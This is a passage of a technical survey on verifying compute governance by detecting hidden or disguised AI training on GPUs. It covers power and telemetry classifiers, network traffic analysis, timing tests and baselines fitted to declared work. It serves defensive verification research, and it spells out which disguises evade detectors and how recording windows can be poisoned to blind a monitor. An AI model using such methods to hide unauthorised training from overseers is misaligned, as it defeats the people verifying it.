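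The six conditions formed separate groups when the researchers plotted their average readings. Training and Rowhammer both kept utilisation near 100%, but training drew 349 W and Rowhammer 237 W, because memory speed limited Rowhammer. The researchers relied on these plots and did not train a classifier, set a threshold or hold back any recordings for testing. The "training" was a loop that multiplied large matrices on one GPU, with no backward pass or optimiser update.

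Two of the imitation attacks also have readings that are hard to believe. The miner supposedly ran the same matrix multiplication as the training job, which should keep utilisation near 100%, but its utilisation was 0% throughout and its power only 87 W. One would expect its combination of high clock speeds, low power and no utilisation from a GPU that has a program loaded but nothing to compute. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about real miners, which normally use as much of the GPU as they can. The data theft repeatedly copied 1 GB from the GPU to main memory, but NVML reported an average of 603 kB a second. At that rate, a single copy would take 28 minutes.

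In the study's earlier runs on shared GPUs, recordings meant to capture idle GPUs showed 99% utilisation because other users' jobs were running. A baseline fitted to those recordings would have treated heavy work as idling. The researchers then reserved each GPU for one job to prevent this.

### Checking a program against its own recordings

When the expected program is known, a monitor can check that program for changes. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recorded hardware performance counter readings from trusted GPU kernels and compared later runs with them. Researchers had long used such counters to detect malware on ordinary processors.

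A programmer adds a short marker function before and after each kernel. The marker performs an operation that ordinary kernels rarely use, so the counters record where each kernel starts and ends. The monitor cuts the recording at the markers and selects the reference for each kernel. It then shifts the two recordings into their best alignment and calculates the correlation between them. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match, and four mismatches in a row raise an alarm. Checking one kernel at a time prevents a delay early in the program from spoiling every later comparison.

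The team recorded each program 100 times for the references, another 100 times during normal runs and 100 times during an attack. The table gives the averages across the programs in each test.

| Attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting memory to run the attacker's code | 96% | 9% |
| Making a neural network skip layers | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing down the GPU's memory | 100% | 4% |

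Short kernels caused most of the problems. For one sorting program, the monitor collected fewer than 20 counter readings per kernel and raised false alarms on 25% of normal runs. Other work on the same GPU also distorted the recordings. An image-recognition network's average similarity to its reference (measured on a different scale from the correlation) was 0.98 when it ran alone, but fell to 0.90 when a simple program that adds lists of numbers ran beside it. The team expects such a drop to increase false alarms.

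This tests the detection of unfamiliar behaviour better than the classification studies do, because the references contained no attacks. Runs of the same program appeared in both the reference and test data, as they would in practice. The monitor needs markers in the program and a reference for each kernel, so it can detect an intruder who corrupts an approved job. But a user who submits a different program could leave out the markers, so the cluster's owner would have to forbid any job without them.

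The counters slow the work and sample too rarely for short kernels, so the team also designed a version with the checking circuits inside the GPU. In simulation, it slowed programs by 4.6% on average. The simulation modelled a GTX 480, a graphics card from 2010, so the slowdown on a current data-centre GPU could be quite different.

### Messages between machines

Scientific programs that span several machines usually communicate through the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard set of functions for sending data. In *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012) tried to identify programs from these messages, using 1,681 logs from 29 scientific programs. Each log entry gave the function, the sender and receiver, the number of bytes and the number of repetitions.

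The best classifier, another random forest, had an F-score of 88.3%. Most errors came from confusing programs that do similar mathematics. Paratec was the hardest to identify, with a recall of 63.1%. The classifier often mistook it for VASP, which is also a materials-science program. In some programs, the pattern of messages also changes with the input. NAMD, which simulates molecules, sends messages between different processors when the arrangement of the molecules changes. A baseline for such a program would need examples from several inputs.

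The F-score probably overstates how well the method would identify a new run. The researchers scored individual log entries, so entries from one run could fall in both the training and test data. They also balanced the number of entries per program before splitting the data, which can put copies of the same entry in both sets. They eventually wanted to detect anomalies by flagging any pattern that was unlikely under every authorised program's model, but they tested only the 29 known programs. The logs came from a library that users include when they compile their programs, so a user could avoid being logged by leaving it out. Records from network switches avoid that weakness, and AI training leaves a distinctive pattern in them.

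### How much data a training step sends

When several GPUs hold copies of a model, they have to add up their gradients at every step and give each GPU the total. This operation is called an all-reduce. A common method arranges the N GPUs in a ring. Each one cuts its gradient, of size S, into N equal pieces, and the exchange has two stages:

- **Adding up.** Each GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the result on. After N − 1 rounds, each GPU holds the complete total for one piece.
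- **Sharing the totals.** The finished pieces travel round the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every GPU has all of them.

Each GPU sends one piece of size S/N in every round, so over both stages it sends

2 × (N − 1) × S/N = 2(N − 1)/N × S

A model with 7 billion parameters has a 14 GB gradient at two bytes per value. On 64 GPUs, each GPU sends 2 × 63/64 × 14 ≈ 27.6 GB per step. According to the thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* on Nvidia's developer forum, the test code for Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, contains the same factor.

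The number of GPUs barely affects this volume. Each GPU would send 24.5 GB in a ring of eight and 28.0 GB in a ring of 1,024. The volume is therefore a good measure of model size but a poor measure of how many GPUs are taking part. It is also large enough to stand out, since a 400-gigabit-per-second link would need at least 0.55 seconds to send 27.6 GB. However, in a single ring with eight GPUs per machine, seven of every eight transfers stay inside the machine, so a network switch would carry about 27.6 GB per step from each machine, rather than from each GPU.

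Four-byte gradients would double the volume given by the formula. NCCL also has methods other than the ring, according to a presentation by ETH Zurich's parallel computing laboratory, SPCL (2025). In some of them the network hardware adds the gradients, so each GPU sends less. Engineers can also store only part of the model on each GPU and collect the rest when needed. If the GPUs collect the parameters once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, each one sends about 41 GB per step in the example above. A monitor would therefore need the approved configuration to infer a model's size from its traffic.

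### Other ways of splitting a model, and inference

Large training jobs usually combine several ways of splitting the work. In *MonkeyTree*, Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi (2026) calculated the traffic for two language models, each on 128 GPUs. In both cases, four copies of the model each occupied 32 GPUs. The table gives the total traffic across all GPUs in one training step.

| Data exchanged | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Crosses the network |
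|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients between copies of the model | 840 GB | 2.1 TB | Yes |
| Results passed between groups of layers | 48 GB | 72 GB | Yes |
| Partial results of single operations | 35.8 TB | 68.8 TB | No |

The ring formula reproduces the gradient figures. With N copies, the total is 2(N − 1) × S, which for Llama 3 is 2 × 3 × 140 GB = 840 GB. The largest exchange by far stays inside individual machines. Across the network, gradients produce about 17 times as much traffic as the messages between groups of layers for Llama 3, and about 29 times as much for GPT-3.

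Other designs produce less regular traffic. *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (2025) lists six main ways to split training, including expert parallelism, which sends different pieces of text to different parts of the model. The traffic between any two GPUs can therefore change with the text.

Where the scheduler places a job also affects what a monitor can record. A ring has one flow into each rack and one out, however many of its GPUs are in that rack. A job that fits in one rack sends nothing beyond that rack's switch, and a job on one machine may send no gradients over the network. On Perlmutter, where 85% of jobs use a single machine, network records would provide no evidence of gradient exchange for most jobs.

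Inference does not exchange gradients, so GPUs have no need to communicate if the model fits on one of them. If the model's layers are split across several machines, each machine passes on a list of numbers for every token. In a model of 7 billion parameters, that list typically has about 4,096 numbers, or 8 kB at two bytes each. A GPU would have to send the lists for more than three million tokens to match the 27.6 GB that it sends in one training step. A busy inference service can produce a lot of traffic over a day, but without the bursts of that size that training produces at the end of every step.

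Inference leaves traces in the traffic between a service and its users. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) ran the same prompt 100 times on each of ten language models and found that the timing of the encrypted replies differed between models. The comparison plots only the most typical run for each model, so it doesn't show how much runs of the same model vary, and all ten models were known in advance.

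Traffic volume also reveals little about a model's design. *FLINT* (2026) examined federated learning, in which many devices train one model by exchanging updates, over a 5G mobile network. Coarse traffic statistics were not enough to tell modern families of models apart. This is probably because, under the ring formula, models with the same number of parameters exchange the same amount of data whatever their internal structure.

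### Recovering whole jobs from switch records

Jiang and colleagues tested how much a provider can learn about training jobs from switch records alone. Their software, LLMPrism, puts any two GPUs that exchange traffic into the same group. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines, because GPUs in one machine can communicate without using the switch. It uses change-point detection to find the pauses between training steps, then uses message sizes to label each pair of GPUs as neighbours in a chain of layers or partners in a gradient exchange. Finally, it corrects inconsistent labels. If GPU A exchanges gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same exchange.

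Using one minute of traffic among 2,880 GPUs, the software found 19 training jobs, which staff confirmed with the users. On five other jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it labelled 96% of pairs correctly before the final check and all of them after it. For another job of the same size, its timeline of the training steps differed by at most 0.3% from a detailed recording made on the machines. An operator could use such output to check the number of machines, how the work is split and the step length against an approved configuration.

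LLMPrism uses fixed rules instead of learning from examples, so it avoids the usual problem of repeated runs appearing in both the training and test data. But its evaluation covered only training jobs. A physics simulation that exchanges data at regular intervals would also form a group with a steady rhythm, and LLMPrism has no step to check whether a group is a training job.

The rule for merging groups could also hide misuse. Suppose the user in the earlier example, who secretly splits 64 GPUs between two training runs, gives each run four GPUs on each of eight machines. LLMPrism first puts the two runs in separate groups, but then merges them because they occupy the same machines, and reports a single job.

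## Laboratory tests in which training is disguised as other work

Someone can try to disguise a training job, for example by slowing it down, varying its load or mixing it with inference. Two studies from 2026 trained classifiers on labelled recordings and tested them against such disguises. Rahman and Tajdari used the GPU's own NVML readings, while Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe on its power cable. Both classifiers recognised nearly all the disguises that appeared in their training data. The held-out strategy test, which uses a kind of disguise missing from the training data, better indicates how well they would detect a new one.

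### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were mostly physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idling. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and reduced each to 166 features, such as how much the power draw varied and how strongly its pattern repeated. A random forest of 400 trees then labelled each window as training or not.

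The classifier's overall accuracy was 98.2%, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. The paper presents these as results for undisguised work, but they come from 1,396 runs, at least 413 of which must have been disguised. The researchers put all windows from a run in either the training data or the test data. This avoids the main weakness of the MIT study, where data from GPUs in the same job may have ended up in both. Different runs of the same program could still appear in both. When the researchers used only undisguised work and left one program at a time out of the training data, accuracy on the omitted program averaged 97.6%.

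The forest needs to use changes in readings over time, because heavy arithmetic alone does not distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference set-ups on an H100 and found that 35% did as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does. They picked borderline cases, so the share on a working cluster is probably lower, but a simple limit on arithmetic would still flag plenty of legitimate inference. For practical use, they propose one forest to separate AI from other work and a second to separate training from inference. The second does not use absolute levels of power and memory use, so a user cannot evade it just by matching another job's levels.

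### Five rounds of attack and defence

The researchers then ran five rounds in which they designed disguises to exploit the classifier's weaknesses and retrained it on recordings of those disguises. This produced 20 families of disguise. The table gives the detection rates for a classifier trained on no disguises and for one trained on every family except the one being tested.

| Type of disguise | No disguises in training data | Only this family left out |
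|---|---|---|
| Changing the level or timing of GPU use | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Disguised training across several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The original classifier missed one family of disguised training entirely, so high accuracy on undisguised work is a poor guide to performance against an opponent. Retraining the classifier on a family raised the detection rate for that family to 100% every time.

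In the held-out tests, detection averaged 95.2% across the 18 families designed without access to the classifier, and 92.2% across all 20. (Gargiulo and Kulp give this average as 98.2%, which is the overall accuracy.) These averages give every family equal weight, whether it has one variant or eleven, so they depend on how the researchers drew up the list of families. Someone hiding a job would also choose the most effective disguise rather than a random one. Among the disguises designed without access to the classifier, keeping GPU utilisation low was the most effective, reducing detection to 59.1%.

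Most of the held-out families also closely resembled families in the training data. The four multi-GPU families are all variations on mixing training with inference, so a classifier tested on one had already been trained on the other three, as well as the single-GPU versions. This may partly explain why it detected at least 99.6% of them. Rahman and Tajdari instead attribute the result to the classifier learning to recognise traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could detect it only indirectly, perhaps from changes in power while GPUs wait for data. All the tests ran on single machines with at most eight GPUs, whereas large training jobs use many machines.

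Some disguises increased power use outside the GPU. The researchers plugged a desktop computer into a power meter and subtracted the GPU's reported power from the total. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 W under four families of disguise that kept the CPU busy. A monitor that compared NVML readings with those from an external meter could therefore detect some activity that NVML alone would miss.

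### An attacker who knows the detector

In the fifth round, the attacker could examine the fourth-round classifier. The best of the resulting disguises evaded it 94% of the time. On held-out data, the retrained classifier detected 87.4% of disguised full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter of an existing model, but only 42.6% of disguised low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so its optimiser updates are brief.

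Even 42.6% may be too optimistic, because these disguises exploited weaknesses in the previous classifier and nobody redesigned them to beat the retrained one. Rahman and Tajdari call for more rounds of redesign and retraining to find out whether an attacker who knows the classifier's weaknesses can always evade detection, and how much speed the attacker would have to give up.

They describe the fifth round as a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator. A LessWrong post, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, argues that such access to the classifier should be the normal assumption. States that distrust each other would insist on inspecting any detector used to verify an agreement between them, so nobody would need to steal it. This objection is strong for international agreements, but a cloud company can more easily keep its detector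 private, although it would have to change the one that Rahman and Tajdari released publicly.

The post suggests publishing the detection method but keeping measurement times secret and random. This would help against an operator who behaves well only during inspections, but would do little against a disguise that runs all the time.

### Five seconds of current

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 ordinary recordings on their H200, each five seconds long. They recorded each of 17 openly available language models, with 4–21 billion parameters, ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. As in the NVML study, one random forest separated AI from other work and another separated training from inference. The classifiers were 97% accurate across the three categories when tested on models missing from their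 training data. A detector that labelled everything as training would have scored 55%.

The detector doesn't need an especially fast probe, since cutting the sampling rate from about ten million readings a second to 38,000 reduced accuracy only from 96.6% to 94.6%. But every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, so the detector wasn't tested on five seconds from the middle of a longer training step. It also wasn't tested on the decode phase of inference, because the inference recordings covered only prompt processing.

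The researchers then added 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals based on variation among the 17 models.

| Disguise | No disguises in training data | Only this disguise left out | Only this model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the work | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixing full fine-tuning with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
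| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

Unfamiliar disguises hindered detection more than unfamiliar models did. Mixing LoRA fine-tuning with inference was the hardest disguise to detect because the optimiser update took up only about 50 milliseconds, or 1%, of the five-second recording. As a result, features calculated over the whole recording barely changed.

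The added rule searches the recording for the update itself, using the dip in current that it causes. The depth of the dip is

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median)

Both quantities here measure the size of the fluctuations in the current. Steady work gives a depth near zero, whereas recordings of LoRA mixed with inference typically reached 0.68. The rule relabels a recording from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold (between 0.32 and 0.47 in these tests) and more than half of the signal's power during the dip lies below 10 kHz. The frequency condition excludes idle pauses, when most of the signal is high-frequency noise.

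NVML readings are too slow for such a rule. Even if a GPU's power fell to zero for 50 milliseconds, a one-second average would drop by only 5%.

The 98–100% in the table is weaker evidence than it appears. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule specifically to detect LoRA mixed with inference, so the disguise was not new to the detector as a whole, even though they left those recordings out of the forest's training data. They also did not try to design a disguise that would beat the rule. They set the threshold so that it would cause no extra false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they had not used to set it.

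The researchers suggest that fast sampling makes these disguises substantially harder to use, and compare their detection rates for LoRA with the 42.6% in the NVML study. The results aren't directly comparable, because the disguises in the NVML study relied on knowledge of a classifier and the researchers' own did not.

### Using a classifier on other GPUs and other work

Recording training examples on every type of GPU would be expensive, so a regulator would want a classifier that also works on new hardware. Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on data from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for eight of them and above 99% for the B200. The training data probably included most of the same programs running on other GPUs, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier handles new programs. The test also seems to have used only undisguised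 jobs.

A classifier trained on one GPU model was less reliable. Its accuracy stayed above 90% when it was trained on one data-centre model and tested on another, but often fell below 50% when it was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre one. A regulator would therefore need recordings from several data-centre models. The researchers tested only Nvidia GPUs released since 2020, not AMD's or Huawei's chips or Google's TPUs.

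A classifier can fail when the work changes, even on the same type of GPU. Kimpson applied the two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to new recordings from an H200 running a model with only 168 million parameters. The version trained on undisguised work missed every window of a training run that shared the GPU with inference. The version also trained on disguised training runs detected that run, but flagged every window of permitted prompt processing as training.

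This result shows a weakness in the held-out strategy tests, which measure how much hidden training a classifier detects but not how much unfamiliar legitimate work it flags. Learning from examples of disguised training may have led the classifier to label a wider range of work as training. A declared-work baseline such as Kimpson's can be built without examples of training, but it requires recordings of every permitted workload.

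### Why concealment has a cost

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy ultimately limits what an evader can hide, because the backward pass roughly triples the computation per token, from about 2P arithmetic operations to 6P for a model with P parameters. An evader can spread the extra work over time or do less of it, but cannot eliminate it without giving up the parameter updates that training requires.

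The argument concerns energy per token, but a power reading does not include the number of tokens. A GPU running at full power for an hour uses about the same energy for training as for inference, but processes only a third as many tokens when training. To use energy as evidence, a monitor would need a trustworthy count of the tokens that the operator processed for legitimate purposes. It would also need a figure for the energy inference normally uses per token, which depends on factors such as how many requests the GPU handles at once.

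Suppose the monitor has this information, and an operator secretly trains on a fraction f of the tokens while declaring all of them as inference. The total computation, as a multiple of what the declared work would need, is

(1 − f) × 1 + f × 3 = 1 + 2f

If the operator trains on 20% of the tokens, the work takes 40% more computation than declared, which should be easy to measure. If the operator trains on only 1%, the excess is 2%. The power readings in the older survey of Nvidia GPUs had errors of roughly 5%, enough to hide training on 2.5% of the tokens. That training would account for about 7% of all the computation, or about 700 GPUs training full-time on a cluster of 10,000.

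Measurement errors that differ between GPUs would partly cancel out across the cluster, but uncertainty about how much energy inference normally uses would remain. Kimpson cites related work in which power readings limited hidden computation much more tightly once the verifier could rerun the declared work.

LoRA weakens the argument further. About half of the computation in the backward pass carries the error back through the layers, and the other half calculates a gradient for each parameter. Because LoRA leaves nearly all the parameters unchanged, it can skip most of that second half. It should therefore need closer to two times than three times as much computation per token as inference, which cuts the excess from 2f to about f.

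The energy argument is therefore most useful against large training runs. Fine-tuning a small model for an hour uses little energy, whatever the ratio between training and inference. Missing such jobs is acceptable under an agreement that limits only the largest runs, but not under a rule against fine-tuning a model for a dangerous purpose.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much concealment slowed training compared with undisguised full fine-tuning. Across the four models for which they report results, training speed fell by 28.1% to 69.3%, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

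The disguises that are hardest to detect don't always reduce training speed the most. On the largest of the four models, mixing LoRA with inference reduced training speed by 34%, compared with 42% for slowing the work and 48% for mixing full fine-tuning with inference. LoRA is normally much faster than full fine-tuning, which partly makes up for the time spent on inference.

That inference might also serve real customers. A company could mix training with their requests, or train in the GPU capacity that those requests leave spare, as in Kimpson's recordings. The training would take longer, but the company would not waste computing time on decoys. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* points out that a performance penalty may deter people who want to make money, but not those who are preparing for catastrophic misuse and are willing to pay and wait.

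Neither study lists reinforcement learning, a common stage in building language models. In this kind of training, a model generates many answers and learns from the scores they receive. Generating the answers is inference, so even an undisguised reinforcement learning job may look like training mixed with inference. A detector tested mainly on continuous training could miss it.

### Checks based on timing and individual kernels

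NVML readings are useless if an operator can forge them, and a current probe requires access to the machine. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh Monfared and colleagues propose a remote test that relies on neither the GPU's readings nor the computer that controls it. A verifier sends calculations to the GPU, checks the answers and measures how long they take, because other work on the chip should delay them.

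Three of the tests occupy different parts of the GPU. One searches for an input whose hash meets a given condition, another performs a long series of squarings that must be done in order, and the third multiplies large matrices on the tensor cores. The tests took longer when the team ran language models on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays in the hash and matrix tests.

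The fourth test checks whether something else is using the GPU's memory. The verifier fills much of the memory with random data, then at an unpredictable time requests a hash that requires access to all parts of the data. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 GB of test data on an H100, this delay exceeded 350 milliseconds. A 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the data out of the GPU's memory, and the delay was clearly visible.

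The team tested these methods alongside inference, never training, so a late answer shows that the GPU is busy but not what it is doing. The team did not set thresholds or measure rates of missed detections and false alarms. The three calculation tests also increase power use and slow down legitimate work. The memory test has little effect on speed but leaves only 20 GB free on an 80 GB chip, so it would be most practical for a GPU that is supposed to be idle. A small hidden job might still fit in the remaining space. The design also lets another GPU of the same model calculate the answers, which is a serious gap if an operator has undeclared chips.

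WAVE, a system by Xu and colleagues (2026), uses hardware performance counters to check the size of a model during inference. According to sept-usc's *Wave*, the code published with the paper, a customer could use it to check that a cloud service is running a model at least as large as promised. A regulator could check that a model does not exceed a permitted size. The software looks for a model size that would contradict the claim but still fit the counter readings. The experiments include attempts to disguise a model's size by splitting up its matrix calculations. WAVE isn't designed to distinguish training from inference, but it could reveal that an operator had replaced an approved model with a larger one.

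The slowdown of 1,200–5,300% that Rahman and Tajdari cite comes from WAVE's use of Nvidia's kernel profiler. A calculation that normally takes one second would take 13 to 54 seconds, so an operator could easily notice a check and run the approved model until the check ended.

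## Baselines fitted only to declared work

A baseline fitted only to declared work needs no examples of training jobs, so it does not depend on anyone predicting how one might be disguised. However, the recordings of declared work must be complete and genuine.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposed fitting baselines to declared work to help verify treaties that restrict AI training. Inspectors would have temporary access to an operator's code to confirm what the chips were running while instruments recorded their activity. Software would then compare later activity with those recordings. Scher and Thiergart expected this to work better than a classifier built elsewhere, partly because the operator's models, software and chips might differ from those in the classifier's examples. A state could also imitate a loose category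 such as "inference" fairly easily. If training normally kept chips 40% busy and inference 20%, an operator could match inference by training at half speed. A recording of a particular model on a particular cluster should be harder to match.

The inspectors would learn commercial and military secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest the inspectors might therefore have to live on site, with limited contact with their home country, though the secrets could be out of date within months or a couple of years. The recordings could at least use harmless prompts, because a model should load the chips in much the same way whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity.

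The proposal left open whether the recordings would stay valid over time, how often they would cause alarms, how finely a verifier would have to define a workload, and whether hidden work would differ enough from declared work. Kimpson tested all four questions on one GPU.

### One GPU and 23.4 hours of current

Kimpson recorded the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 GPU over 62 runs totalling 23.4 hours. The declared work was a small language model's prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer), plus idle time. The undeclared work was undisguised training, non-AI calculation, and training disguised in five ways. In time-sharing, the GPU alternated between training and declared inference, while in co-location it ran both at once. The other three made the timing irregular, padded out the training, or capped the GPU's power.

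The isolation forest was fitted to 680 five-second windows (the fit set), of which 340 were decode, 170 prefill and 170 idling. Its threshold, a score of 0.629, was set on a separate 340 windows (the threshold set), half decode and half idling. Together, the two sets hold 85 minutes of recordings.

The forest flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including all five disguises, but the margin was small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while windows of hidden training, undisguised training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The two ranges overlapped only at the first window of each decode run. The hardest case was a co-location run in which the training was not slowed down. Its lowest score was 0.658, just above the range of 0.545 to 0.641 in which the threshold moved when Kimpson resampled the runs in the threshold set.

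Kimpson measured these detection rates on recordings from the development stage. The monitor's results come from a separate test day scored later, so they are better evidence of how it would handle new data. The monitor ran continuously and detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden by time-sharing. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, about as short as the persistence rule allows, so the monitor must often have flagged a window that contained only about a second of training. In 47 of the episodes, an alarm was already active when the training began, presumably left over from the previous episode. Kimpson counted these as detected, provided that the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.

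The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came during idling. Only 0.475 hours were active inference, all of it decode, and they produced no alarms. That is too short a time to rule out a high alarm rate. If alarms occur at random at a rate of F per hour, the chance of none in 0.475 hours is e^(−0.475F), which falls to 5% when F is 6.3. The 95% upper limit on the alarm rate during active inference is therefore 6.3 per hour, or about 150 per GPU per day.

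It would take three days of decode without an alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one alarm a day. A cluster with 10,000 GPUs would need a far lower rate. To show that the rate is below one alarm per GPU per year would take three GPU-years without an alarm, which 1,000 GPUs could complete in just over a day if they all behaved alike.

### Declared work missing from the recordings

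Kimpson then left declared workloads out of the baseline to see how it would fail. Without prefill in the fit set, the forest flagged every prefill window. Prefill is limited by arithmetic speed and decode by memory speed, so recordings of one do not cover the other, even for the same model. With prefill included, the forest flagged only one of 170 prefill windows, though it had been fitted to those same windows. One forest can therefore cover all three kinds of declared work if the verifier records each kind.

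The effect of leaving out idle time depended greatly on which set it was missing from. The table compares the complete baseline with two versions fitted only to decode.

| Fit set | Threshold set | Threshold | Co-location windows flagged | Effect on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | All | Few alarms |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | All | Every idle window flagged |
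| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | None | No more alarms than the complete baseline |

When idle time was missing from both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, so the problem was obvious.

If idle time is missing only from the fit set, the monitor fails without raising alarms. A forest fitted to decode gives idle windows high scores because the fit set contains no recordings like them. In the threshold set, those scores raise the 95th percentile, which serves as the threshold, to 0.786, higher than any score from co-located training. The monitor then accepts idle time, decode and hidden training. The raised threshold could also suppress the constant alarms that would otherwise reveal that another workload, such as prefill, is missing from the baseline.

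A verifier can guard against this mistake by checking that every workload in the threshold set is also in the fit set. The check is simple if the recordings are labelled accurately, but an operator who wants to hide training has a reason to falsify the labels.

### Training during the recording

The threshold set is easy to poison. Kimpson added windows of undisguised training to the set's 340 windows and left the fit set unchanged. Adding 18 windows, or 90 seconds of training, cut detection of the hardest co-location run from 100% to zero. The monitor also gave fewer false alarms, because the added windows had raised its threshold.

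The number 18 follows from the way the threshold is set. By design, 5% of the threshold set scores above it. When high-scoring training makes up more than 5% of the set, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. With k training windows among 340 declared ones, this requires

k / (340 + k) > 0.05

and the smallest whole number that satisfies it is 18. The same calculation gives four windows for a 1% threshold and 38 for a 10% threshold, exactly the numbers that Kimpson found.

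A stricter threshold is therefore easier to corrupt, which is a problem for large clusters because they need very low false-positive rates. If the threshold is set so that only one window in 100,000 exceeds it, two windows of training could corrupt a recording that lasts almost six days.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves a general version of the result for detectors that use a set of normal examples to guarantee a maximum false-positive rate. If some of those examples are really outliers, and outliers usually score higher than normal data, the detector flags too few cases, so it stays within the false-positive limit but misses more outliers. Experiments on nine datasets showed the same pattern.

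Deleting the highest-scoring examples is a poor remedy because some of them are normal, and removing those increases false alarms. Bashari and colleagues instead suggest having a person check the highest-scoring examples and remove only confirmed outliers. If the set used to choose the threshold is as small as Kimpson's, that might mean checking a few dozen windows. The checker would need evidence beyond the measured current, such as a trustworthy record of the code that ran. The method also assumes that nobody chose the outliers to defeat it, but an operator could pick training that scores only slightly higher than declared work.

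Corrupting the fit set requires a larger share of training windows, and the effect depends on the kind of training being detected. Kimpson added 50 windows (about four minutes) of undisguised training to the 680 declared windows. The forest then missed every window of a held-out full fine-tuning run but still flagged every window of LoRA training. The hardest co-location run was less affected. Its median detection rate was 35% with 500 training windows added and fell to zero with 1,000, when training made up 60% of the fit set.

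Again, there was no rise in false alarms to show that the fit set contained training. The forest flagged 0.6% of declared windows when the fit set was clean and none when it contained the most training. Kimpson measured these rates on windows that were in the fit set, so they may not hold for new recordings of declared work.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that measures each item's distance from the centre of its past data. They found that an attacker with no external constraints can poison the detector effectively, but that suitable constraints can make the attack arbitrarily difficult. These include limits on the attacker's share of the data and on the false-positive rate. A limit on false positives would not have helped in Kimpson's tests, where false positives fell as the poisoning increased. Limiting the attacker's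 share of the data requires someone other than the operator to control the recording, since an operator alone with the GPU can choose all of the data.

Kimpson concludes that a verifier must witness the recording and make sure the operator cannot train during it. Inspectors who verify nuclear warheads by comparing them with a reference warhead face a similar difficulty, because they must first show that the reference is genuine.

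*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a verifier could run the declared work on similar chips in a secure cluster, instead of on the operator's machines, and record its physical signature there. The operator could not slip training into the recording, but a hidden backdoor in the chips might still alter the signature. Running the same code on different hardware and comparing the results is a partial defence. It is also unclear how well recordings from one GPU would apply to another, since Kimpson tested only one, and even that GPU's behaviour varied from day to day.

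### Known training as a check

A monitor that raises few alarms may be broken, so a verifier needs to test it with training that it ought to detect. A single test run would expose the fault in the decode-only baseline with idle time in its threshold set, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training.

The same test is falsely reassuring when training has contaminated the threshold set. With 18 training windows added to that set, the monitor still flagged at least 99.66% of undisguised training but completely missed the hardest co-location run. Undisguised training scores far enough above the original threshold to stay detectable when the threshold rises, but the monitor stops detecting co-located training sooner because its scores are closer to those of declared work.

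The type of training used in the test also matters. A verifier who tested the contaminated fit set using only LoRA would find every window flagged and might never learn that full fine-tuning now went undetected.

Kimpson therefore recommends test runs that resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training they represent. This brings back part of the problem the method was meant to avoid. The forest can be built without examples of disguised training, but the verifier needs such examples to test it, and an operator may invent a disguise that is closer to declared work than any of the tests. The tests need not produce a trained model, though. Kimpson's monitor flagged every window of a run that discarded its updates, so a verifier could probably use such runs.

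### Changes from one day to the next

The complete baseline included decode from three runs and gave stable results across five runs recorded over five days. A baseline from a single session was much less reliable. Kimpson fitted a forest to ten windows from about four minutes of one decode run and repeated this with runs from three different days. The forests flagged an average of 29% of decode from the other days.

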